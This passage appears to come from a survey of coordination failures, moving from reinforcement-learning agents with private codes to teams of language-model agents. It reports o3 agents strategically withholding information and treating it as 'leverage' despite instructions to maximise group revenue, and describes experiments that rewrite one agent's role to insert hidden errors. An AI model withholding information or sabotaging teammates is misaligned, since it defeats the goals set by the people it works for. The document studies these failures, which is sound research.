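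Results improved partly because agents learned when to commit to a recipe. An agent trained with fixed partners learns to wait and see which recipe its partner chooses, but two such agents can wait for each other indefinitely. The final agent in nested training had practised with partners that waited, so it learned to commit first, and did so in 79.6 per cent of games. Agents from the other methods committed first in 23.3 to 46.0 per cent. In a study with 25 people, teams with the nested agent completed 79.6 per cent of their games, compared with 52.0 per cent for the strongest alternative.

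Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind*, created an unusually diverse set of training partners for Overcooked. They found that whether the partners encouraged an agent to model what others would do mattered more than how differently the partners behaved. Adding more kinds of partner is therefore not always the best way to improve coordination.

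Some agents should be able to adapt without changing their parameters, by using the record of earlier interactions as an input. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) found that, for two kinds of agent, scores with new teammates stayed flat over repeated episodes, even when the agents received a record of the teammates' actions. The problem was therefore probably in how the agents' networks interpreted or used this information.

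### Failing at first and failing after practice

Two agents that fail to cooperate at first might still learn to do so. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, tested this in Hanabi by letting one agent continue training with a new partner that did not learn. Some of the learners had been trained by off-belief learning, which avoids private codes by having each agent interpret earlier moves as if its partner had chosen them at random. These agents coordinated well with others trained by the same method but poorly with agents trained through ordinary self-play.

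Further training improved the agents' scores, but they needed millions of games to adapt to partners trained by other methods. Even after tuning the learning settings, Nekoei and colleagues found no method that adapted well in fewer than thousands of games. Such retraining would be of little use to an agent that has only a few games to adapt to its partner.

To measure how much a team loses while it adapts, Nekoei and colleagues use "adaptation regret". Over *T* games, it is

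*R* = *TC* − (*C*₁ + *C*₂ + … + *C*ₜ),

where *C* is the best possible score, 25 in Hanabi, the other terms are the scores in successive games, and the last of them is the score in game *T*. An agent that scores 5 in each of its first 1,000 games and 20 in each of the next 1,000 has a total regret of 25,000, or 12.5 points per game. Its final score of 20 would hide most of this loss.

Agents that play well with new partners at first do not necessarily adapt to them quickly. With many partners, ordinary self-play agents initially improved about as fast as off-belief agents, although the off-belief agents eventually reached higher scores. Agents trained with Other-Play adapted less well than similar agents trained without it.

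Relearning can be slow because a confident agent rarely tries anything else. Suppose a parameter *θ* sets *s* through the usual S-shaped curve, *s* = 1/(1 + *e*^−*θ*). The slope with respect to *θ* is 2(*t* − ½) × *s*(1 − *s*). The factor *s*(1 − *s*) is 0.25 for an undecided sender but only 0.0099 for one that uses the wrong code 99 per cent of the time, so the confident sender begins to relearn about 25 times more slowly. The agents in Nekoei and colleagues' tests learned by estimating the value of each action instead, so this calculation does not fully explain their results.

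Learned coordination is therefore not always brittle. Agents trained by standard self-play often fail with a partner from another training run, but some training methods nearly eliminate this failure when the partner has trained in the same way. Failure is more common with a partner that trained differently, though further practice can reduce it if the agents have enough time.

### When messages are lost or altered

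Messages can also get lost between agents that share a code. One common defence is to delete some messages at random during training, so that the receiver learns another way to choose its action. This protects the pair against failures in the first two links, signalling and perception. How much performance the pair loses depends on whether the receiver can tell that a message is missing.

Suppose that in the two-state game the sender lights a lamp in state 1 and leaves it dark in state 2. The receiver also has a weak clue, which is right 70 per cent of the time. If half of the lamp signals are lost, a dark lamp might mean state 2 or a lost signal. When the lamp is dark, the receiver can assume state 2 or follow its clue. Alternatively, the designers can give each state its own light, so that darkness always means a lost signal.

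| Receiver's rule | Success with no losses | Success with half of signals lost |
|---|---|---|
| Take a dark lamp to mean state 2 | 100% | 75% |
| Follow own clue when the lamp is dark | 85% | 77.5% |
| Use a separate light for each state, and own clue when both are dark | 100% | 85% |

With a single lamp, training for lost signals gains 2.5 percentage points when half the signals are lost but loses 15 points when none are. It helps only when more than about 43 per cent of signals are lost (0.3/0.7). Separate lights avoid this trade-off because they show the receiver when to use its own clue. But the sender must then signal in both states, which matters if signalling takes time or energy.

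Noise that changes one message into another is harder to handle, because the receiver cannot tell that the message has changed. Adding noise during training teaches the receiver how far to trust a message. If the noise reverses 10 per cent of messages, they are still more reliable than the receiver's own clue, so the receiver should follow them. If it reverses 40 per cent, the clue is more reliable, and the receiver learns to ignore the messages. It still ignores them when they later become perfect, and so succeeds 70 per cent of the time instead of 100 per cent. Training with too much noise, which is meant to protect the pair from failures in the earlier links of the chain, can therefore break the last link.

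A receiver with several senders can also compare their messages and follow the majority. Suppose each message is right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

| Senders | Success by majority vote |
|---|---|
| One | 90% |
| Three | 97.2% |
| Three, one of which always sends the wrong message | 81% |
| Five, one of which always sends the wrong message | 94.8% |
| Three, all with their code reversed | 2.8% |

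Voting protects the pair against independent errors but requires extra senders and messages. With only three senders, one that always misleads makes the vote less reliable than a single honest sender. If all the senders share a controller, a fault in it can reverse every message at once. Voting is then worse than relying on one reversed sender, which would still be right 10 per cent of the time. Comparing messages therefore protects a team from a fault in one member but not from a mutation shared by every member of a clonal team.

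### Informative messages that nobody uses

Agents can have a working message channel without communicating. Researchers distinguish positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend on what it observes or is about to do, from positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does. They can test for signalling by checking whether the messages predict the sender's observations or actions. To test for listening, they can replace a message and see whether the receiver acts differently, as in the ablation experiments on evolved pairs.

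In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019), Lowe and colleagues trained agents to play simple games in which each could send a message before acting. The messages carried information about the sender's next action but had no effect on the other agent. The researchers thought the messages were informative because the sender's network used the same internal features to choose its action and its message. Cangelosi and Parisi had found a similar effect in evolved foragers, whose signals became informative even when nobody received them.

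If no agent responds to the messages, silencing the sender does no immediate harm. But an informative message may still help communication start later, as producer biases did in evolved foragers.

A pair of agents can show both positive signalling and positive listening and still fail. When two perfect teams with opposite codes swap partners, each sender's messages still depend completely on the state and each receiver's actions still depend completely on the messages, but the new pairs fail every time. To detect this problem, researchers also have to measure whether the receiver's response earns the intended reward.

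### How shared reward affects silence

Most of these experiments give every agent the same reward. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* reports that the same is true of the vast majority of research on teamwork with unfamiliar partners. Agents that share a reward gain nothing by withholding useful information, unless sending it lowers that reward.

Suppose the agents in the two-state game earn different rewards for each success, 1 for the receiver and *k* for the sender. The sender's slope becomes 2*k*(*t* − ½), while the receiver's remains 2(*s* − ½). If *k* is positive, the agents still learn a shared code, but more slowly as *k* shrinks. At *k* = 0.01, a small shared preference grows at a tenth of the rate it does when both earn 1. If *k* is zero, training has no effect on the sender's messages. If *k* is negative, the sender learns to use whichever code the receiver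 does not expect, the receiver adjusts, and the sender switches again. Mirolli and Parisi's foragers went through a similar cycle.

Experiments with trained agents also suggest that communication depends on a shared interest. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), Cao and colleagues had two agents divide a set of items that each valued differently. The agents could make formal offers and exchange free messages with no fixed meaning. Agents rewarded only for their own results used the offers but did not learn to use the free messages effectively, whereas agents rewarded for their joint result learned to use them effectively.

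Noukhovitch and colleagues showed in *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) that partly competing agents can learn to communicate through standard training methods, and that they communicate more when their interests overlap more. They also returned to the negotiation game and found that communication emerged only if both agents benefited from it. When they changed the game slightly so that both could benefit, even self-interested agents learned to communicate.

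### Teams that stay silent despite a shared reward

Agents may also fail to communicate when they share a reward completely. Cope and McBurney (2024), in *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*, consider a sender that can either signal or do something else that earns the team a fixed reward *u*. The receiver has to guess which of *n* equally likely states the sender has seen, and a correct guess earns the team 1. If the sender never signals, the best the team can expect is

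*α* = *u* + 1/*n*.

Suppose the sender signals a fraction *q* of the time, and the receiver is right with probability *a* when it does. The team then earns *α*(1 − *q*) + *aq*, which is greater than *α*, the reward for silence, only if *a* is greater than *α*. With four states and *u* = 0.4, silence earns 0.65 and perfect communication earns 1. A receiver that guesses at random is right 25 per cent of the time, and signalling earns more than silence only once the receiver's accuracy passes 65 per cent. An improvement from 25 to 30 per cent is not enough, so a method that keeps only immediate improvements can leave the team silent.

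Cope and McBurney suggest overcoming this by adding useful signals from another source. If food sometimes emits a signal, and the receiver cannot tell whether a signal came from the food or its partner, the receiver benefits from learning to approach the signal even while its partner is silent. Once the receiver does this, the partner can get help by imitating the food's signal.

This makes the change much more likely to evolve, because the receiver already responds correctly and only the sender has to change. In Cope and McBurney's analysis, a suitable mutation in the sender has probability *p*/*m*, where *m* is the number of actions available to it. If the receiver responds at random, both have to change at once, which has a probability below *p*²/(*mn*). With *p* = 0.01 and four states, the double change is at least 400 times less likely.

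Cope and McBurney tested the idea with two agents that had to meet at a resource on a grid to collect it. Sending a signal used a turn that an agent could have spent moving. In separate experiments, they evolved some agents by mutation and selection and trained others by reinforcement learning. Three of ten evolutionary runs succeeded with signals that agents could imitate, and three of ten succeeded with signals they could not. The successful runs did better when imitation was possible, but so few runs are weak evidence of how reliable the benefit is.

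The reinforcement learning experiment used a larger grid, and all the runs succeeded. Cope and McBurney compared agents that could imitate all, one or none of the resource's five signals.

| Signals that agents could imitate | Average reward | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 8.51 | 0.91 |
| One | 11.90 | 1.26 |
| None | 9.84 | 7.92 |

Agents that could imitate all five signals began to improve earliest and had much less varied results than agents that could imitate none, but they ended with the lowest average reward, probably because they could not tell a partner from a resource. Agents that could imitate one signal and also had signals of their own did best. Their use of the imitated signal rose sharply when their reward began to increase and fell once performance levelled off.

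## Teams of language-model agents: information withheld, ignored or not acted on

Agents from separate reinforcement learning runs can fail to work together because each has learned a private code. Agents built on language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text, mostly avoid this problem because they have learned the same written languages. If a new team member writes that a bridge is about to flood, its partners can understand the message. But the agent that holds the fact still has to share it, and a partner has to notice it among many other messages and act on it.

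A language-model agent consists of a model, a prompt that sets its role and instructions, a record of the conversation and often some tools, such as a program that runs code. In place of mutation, researchers studying teams of these agents replace an agent's model, rewrite its prompt or role, or insert errors into its messages. If every agent runs on the same model, the team resembles a clonal team, because a new version of the model changes every member at once. Rewriting one member's prompt is more like a mutation in one robot among unrelated companions.

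### What goes wrong in ordinary teams

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied teams that nobody had deliberately damaged. The researchers collected 1,642 execution traces, full records of what the agents wrote and did, from seven systems. Some imitate a software company, with separate agents for design, coding and testing.

Human experts first read about 150 traces and described the failures without a fixed list of categories. Three of them then independently labelled the same small sets of traces, compared their labels and revised the definitions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when labellers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement rose from 0.24 to 0.88, and by then they had 14 categories of failure. Labelling every trace by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers had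 a language model, OpenAI's o1, apply the categories. Its agreement with the experts was 0.77.

Three of the categories correspond roughly to the links of the coordination chain. Cemri and colleagues do not make this comparison themselves.

| Link | Category of failure | Share of all labelled failures |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Withholding information | 0.8% |
| Perception | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
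| Action | Mismatch between reasoning and action | 13.2% |

The third match is the loosest, because an agent can act against its own reasoning even when no partner has told it anything. Also, an agent that ignores a message may have read it but given it no weight, which would be a failure to act on it.

The low figure for withholding does not show that agents nearly always share what they know. A reader has to notice both that an agent had a useful fact and that its partners lacked it, which is harder than spotting a false statement or a repeated step. The systems also leave less room for withholding than some others would. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that their agents share a workspace and a central coordinating program. When each agent keeps its own private records, a team can also fail because no one discovers that a partner has an ability the team needs.

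The labels also do not show which failure caused a team to miss its goal. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators read failed traces and named the responsible agent and the decisive step. Before they discussed their answers, their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale similar to kappa. The failure is easier to locate in an experiment that controls what each agent knows.

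### When each agent holds a different fact

Psychologists use "hidden profile" tasks to study how groups pool information. Each member of the group receives some common facts, which favour a wrong answer, and a private fact that no one else has. The group can find the right answer only by combining the private facts. According to a meta-analysis described in *Consilience* (2026), human groups spend much more time discussing the common facts than the private ones, and they choose correctly less often than groups in which everyone has all the facts.

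Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave language-model agents tasks in which each agent held some facts the others lacked. In one task, four agents choose where to go in an emergency. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town offers shelter and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two hold facts about a supply truck and a fire that count against the tunnel to East Town. North Hill is the correct choice, but if even one agent doesn't share what it knows, one of the wrong options can look safe.

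In tests of 15 models on 65 tasks, groups with the facts split among their members chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7 per cent of the time. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored 67.1 per cent with the facts split and 98.1 per cent with full information.

People also found the tasks hard. On three of them, the researchers compared human groups with groups of GPT-4.1 agents.

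| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed about 54 per cent of the gap between the first and last columns for humans, but only 31 per cent for GPT-4.1.

To find the broken link, Li and colleagues forced every agent to disclose all its facts in its first message. On a set of 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's score rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent. The agents could therefore understand and combine the facts once they had them. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents fail to bring the facts out, which is a failure of the signal link.

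Another of their tests complicates this conclusion for Gemini-2.5-Flash. They added a "secretary", an agent that summarised each round what the others had disclosed. GPT-4.1's score rose only to 24.1 per cent, but Gemini-2.5-Flash's rose to 71.3 per cent. Since the secretary could repeat only what others had already mentioned, the Gemini agents in many of the failed discussions had probably shared the facts but not used them, unless the summaries also prompted agents to disclose more.

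The starting scores on these 18 tasks are surprisingly low, given that Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55.0 per cent on the whole benchmark and GPT-4.1's published results imply about 34 per cent. Since 15 of the 18 tasks were a random sample, the researchers may have run or scored these discussions differently. The size of the improvements is therefore uncertain, but both models succeed almost every time when all the facts are shared.

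Requiring agents to share information helped more than asking them to. On the three tasks in the table, telling agents that they had different information raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3 to 36.7 per cent, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7 per cent. Under a fixed procedure, each agent had to give one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, for two rounds. The agents then summarised the evidence and voted. This raised GPT-4.1's score on the 18 tasks to 80.0 per cent, although the agents were not told that they held different facts.

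A larger group is more likely to include an agent that doesn't share its fact. If each agent independently shares its fact with probability 0.8, all the facts are shared 51 per cent of the time in a group of three and 21 per cent in a group of seven. In tests by Li and colleagues, discussion raised GPT-4.1's score by 34.8 percentage points in groups of three but only 0.6 points in groups of seven. The gain did not fall steadily with size, as groups of six gained more than groups of five, and there were only five tasks for each of the larger sizes.

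### Making one member faulty

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, introduced errors through one member of a working team without telling the others. In one method, a language model rewrote the agent's role description so that it would still do its job but make errors that were hard to spot. In the other, a program intercepted the agent's messages and put errors into a fixed share of the lines, normally a fifth. This left the agent itself unchanged and corrupted only what its partners received.

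The researchers compared six systems with three kinds of structure. In a linear team, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat team, all the agents talk to one another. In a hierarchical team, a member such as a judge receives work from several others.

| Structure | Average loss with one faulty member |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 5.5% |
| Flat | 10.5% |
| Linear | 23.7% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of hierarchy to duplicated work. In one hierarchical system, two agents debate, and a judge that sees both answers can choose the sound one. In the linear systems, the faulty agent writes the code, and no other agent writes a second version. A linear team with two independent coders might therefore do better than these results suggest.

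The choice of tasks may also have widened the difference. Errors reduced performance by 22.6 per cent in programming but only 4.7 per cent in translation. One of the two linear systems and one of the two flat ones did only programming, whereas both hierarchical systems did all four kinds of task.

Because the agents talk in ordinary language, partners can sometimes repair a fault by pointing it out. Faulty agents that ran on GPT-3.5 gradually lost track of the instruction to make errors and followed their partners' requests for corrections. GPT-4o, a more capable model, followed the harmful instruction more reliably, and the loss from the same rewritten role rose from 11.4 to 18.2 per cent. Both models are now old, and Huang and colleagues did not test any others.

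To make teams more resistant, the researchers also told every agent to challenge the messages it received and added an inspector to review and correct messages. Together, these measures recovered up to 96.4 per cent of the lost performance in the two systems that were more vulnerable.

A change in one member's prompt can also help a team. Li and colleagues told one agent in a group of four to disagree with the others. With GPT-4.1, the group's score rose from 23.3 to 49.2 per cent, probably because the dissent stopped the agents from settling too early on the answer favoured by the facts they all had. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, the group had already been pooling its facts well, and the same change reduced its score from 88.9 to 30.6 per cent.

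### Replacing one member's model

A new model can disrupt a trained team even if it is more capable than the one it replaces. In *TeamTR* (2026), researchers trained three agents together to solve problems, using models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. After 20 stages of training, they replaced the smallest model with a newer one that had 8 billion parameters. Performance on a set of competition mathematics problems immediately fell by 18 per cent, then gradually recovered as the team continued training.

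The drop largely disappeared when the researchers first adjusted the new model on 500 sample contexts, until its outputs met the divergence limit used in the team's training. Restarting training for the whole team was less efficient, and within the same training budget the restarted team did not catch up with the team that received the adjusted model.

The swap does not show what caused the failure. The new agent may not have followed the format its partners expected, or the partners may have adapted to the old agent's habits. Joint training could produce such habits even though all the agents write in a language that outsiders can read. A shared language offers no protection when agents exchange their networks' internal states instead of words. *LatBridge* (2026) proposes a way to keep this communication working after a model is replaced.

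Comparing a team before and after a swap doesn't separate the new model's ability from its fit with what it inherits. Two other studies separate these better. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) compares a model that takes over another model's earlier sessions with the same model continuing from its own. It also limits the comparison to cases in which both models had the same successes and failures before the swap. In *The Handoff Tax* (2026), one model takes over a half-finished programming task from another without being told of the change. The files stay as the first model left them, and the researchers vary only how much the second model can read about the earlier work, so any differences in the results must come from the information passed on.

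### Withholding when sharing costs nothing

The agents in the hidden-profile tasks did not know which of their facts the others lacked. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed this difficulty. Ten agents, all running on the same model, had to complete tasks that each required four pieces of information. A public directory listed who held each piece, and agents could request and send pieces without penalty or limit, keeping a copy of whatever they sent. Sharing did not change an agent's own recorded revenue, which depended only on the tasks it submitted, but each agent's instructions were to maximise the revenue of the whole group.

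A simple program that requested every missing piece, answered every request and submitted every finished task completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. The researchers measured each model against this result, then automated one side of the exchange at a time. A team that still does badly when the system makes all the requests should be failing to send, while one that still does badly when the system answers all the requests must be failing to ask or to submit.

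The table shows six of the eight models. The first three columns of figures are percentages of the program's result. The fourth is the share of the agents' private notes that contained language about withholding, bargaining or putting their own tasks first. The last two show how output changed when the prompt spelled out the best procedure and when agents earned a bonus of a tenth of a task's value for each piece they shared, respectively.

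| Model | Normal | Requests automated | Replies automated | Notes on withholding | With procedure | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 39.3% | +83% | +191% |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | 0.1% | +25% | +20% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | 8.1% | +99% | +75% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 | 0.1% | +21% | +10% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | 0.3% | +64% | +20% |
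| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | 0.0% | +2% | +1% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash did well when the system made requests on its behalf, so its main problem was failing to ask. The first three models did well when the system answered requests on their behalf, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models fail mainly at cooperation.

This conclusion is doubtful for o3-mini. In the normal condition, its agents answered about 95 per cent of requests. Automating the requests reduced the team's output by two thirds, which would be strange if the agents had simply been unwilling to share. The automatic system asked for every missing piece in every round, and the number of requests may have overwhelmed the agents. With automatic requests, they answered 76.5 per cent of requests and submitted only 60.7 per cent of the tasks for which they had all the pieces. If each of the four pieces arrived independently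 with probability 0.765, all four would arrive 34 per cent of the time. Submitting 61 per cent of those tasks would give a completion rate of 21 per cent, close to the observed 17.2 per cent. This calculation ignores repeated requests, but a moderate failure to reply and a failure to submit can together explain most of the collapse.

The evidence that agents withheld information deliberately is much stronger for o3. Its agents wrote about "leverage" and bargaining although the environment had no market, and one called a piece of information a future bargaining chip. But in another note, an agent wrote, "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." Agents always kept a copy of the information they sent, so this one seems to have held it back partly because it misunderstood the rules.

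The bonus almost tripled o3's output, more than the written procedure did, as one would expect if the agents were responding to their own rewards. But the share of requests they answered rose only from 60.1 to 68.6 per cent, while the share of completed sets they submitted rose from 44.6 to 77.4 per cent, even though the bonus did not reward submission. By the same rough calculation as before, these two increases contributed about equally to the gain, so the bonus did more than overcome an unwillingness to share.

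All eight models date from 2025, and developers have since released several newer generations, so the experiment is better evidence of how such teams fail than of how often current agents withhold information.

### Omission, inability and strategic silence

An agent that has a fact its partner needs may fail to send it for different reasons. In omission, the agent could send the fact, but nothing in its prompt or the conversation leads it to do so. In inability, it cannot deliver the fact, for example because it loses it in a long record or writes its message in a format the system rejects. In strategic silence, it keeps the fact back because of what it would gain or lose by sharing. All three count as withholding and can look the same in a trace.

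Experimenters can distinguish them by changing the agent's situation and watching what it sends.

| Test | Omission | Inability | Strategic silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the fact directly, with nothing at stake | Agent sends it | Agent still fails | Agent sends it |
| Mention sharing in the prompt, without a reward | Agent shares more | Little change | Little change |
| Reward sharing, with the same wording otherwise | Little further change | Little change | Agent shares more |
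| Make the partner's success reduce the agent's reward | Little change | Little change | Agent shares less |

The second and third tests should be run together, because a reward for sharing also reminds the agent to share. Yadav and colleagues' written procedure partly controls for that reminder. GPT-5-mini improved more with the procedure than with the bonus, which suggests that its agents needed clearer instructions at least as much as a reward. Of the models in the table, only o3 improved more with the bonus. The procedure also told agents when to make requests and submit tasks, so a cleaner control would mention only sharing.

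The agents in the hidden-profile experiments had no reason to compete, and they scored higher when the prompt mentioned sharing. The most natural explanation for much of their silence is therefore that they left information out without meaning to withhold it. This may not explain all of the silence, since GPT-4.1 agents told to share everything still scored well below what they scored with full information.

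The fourth test matters most for strategic silence because it gives the agent a motive to withhold information and checks whether its messages change. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a suitable setting where one drone sees the whole area and is another drone's only source of information. The first drone can report the targets and their values accurately or distort them. The experimenters know what it has observed, so they can compare its messages with those that truthful reporting could have produced. Running the same task with shared and with conflicting rewards would show whether the drone withholds more when it benefits from doing so. In evolved robots, such a motive affected behaviour only through many generations of selection for concealment, but a language-model agent can respond to a motive described in its prompt.

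An agent's private notes can support these tests but cannot replace them. Yadav and colleagues found the notes on withholding by searching for words and phrases, which can also turn up notes in which an agent decides against withholding. They acknowledge that a model's notes may justify a choice without having caused it. An agent may also omit a fact without writing about it, as o3-mini's agents perhaps did when they left requests unanswered.
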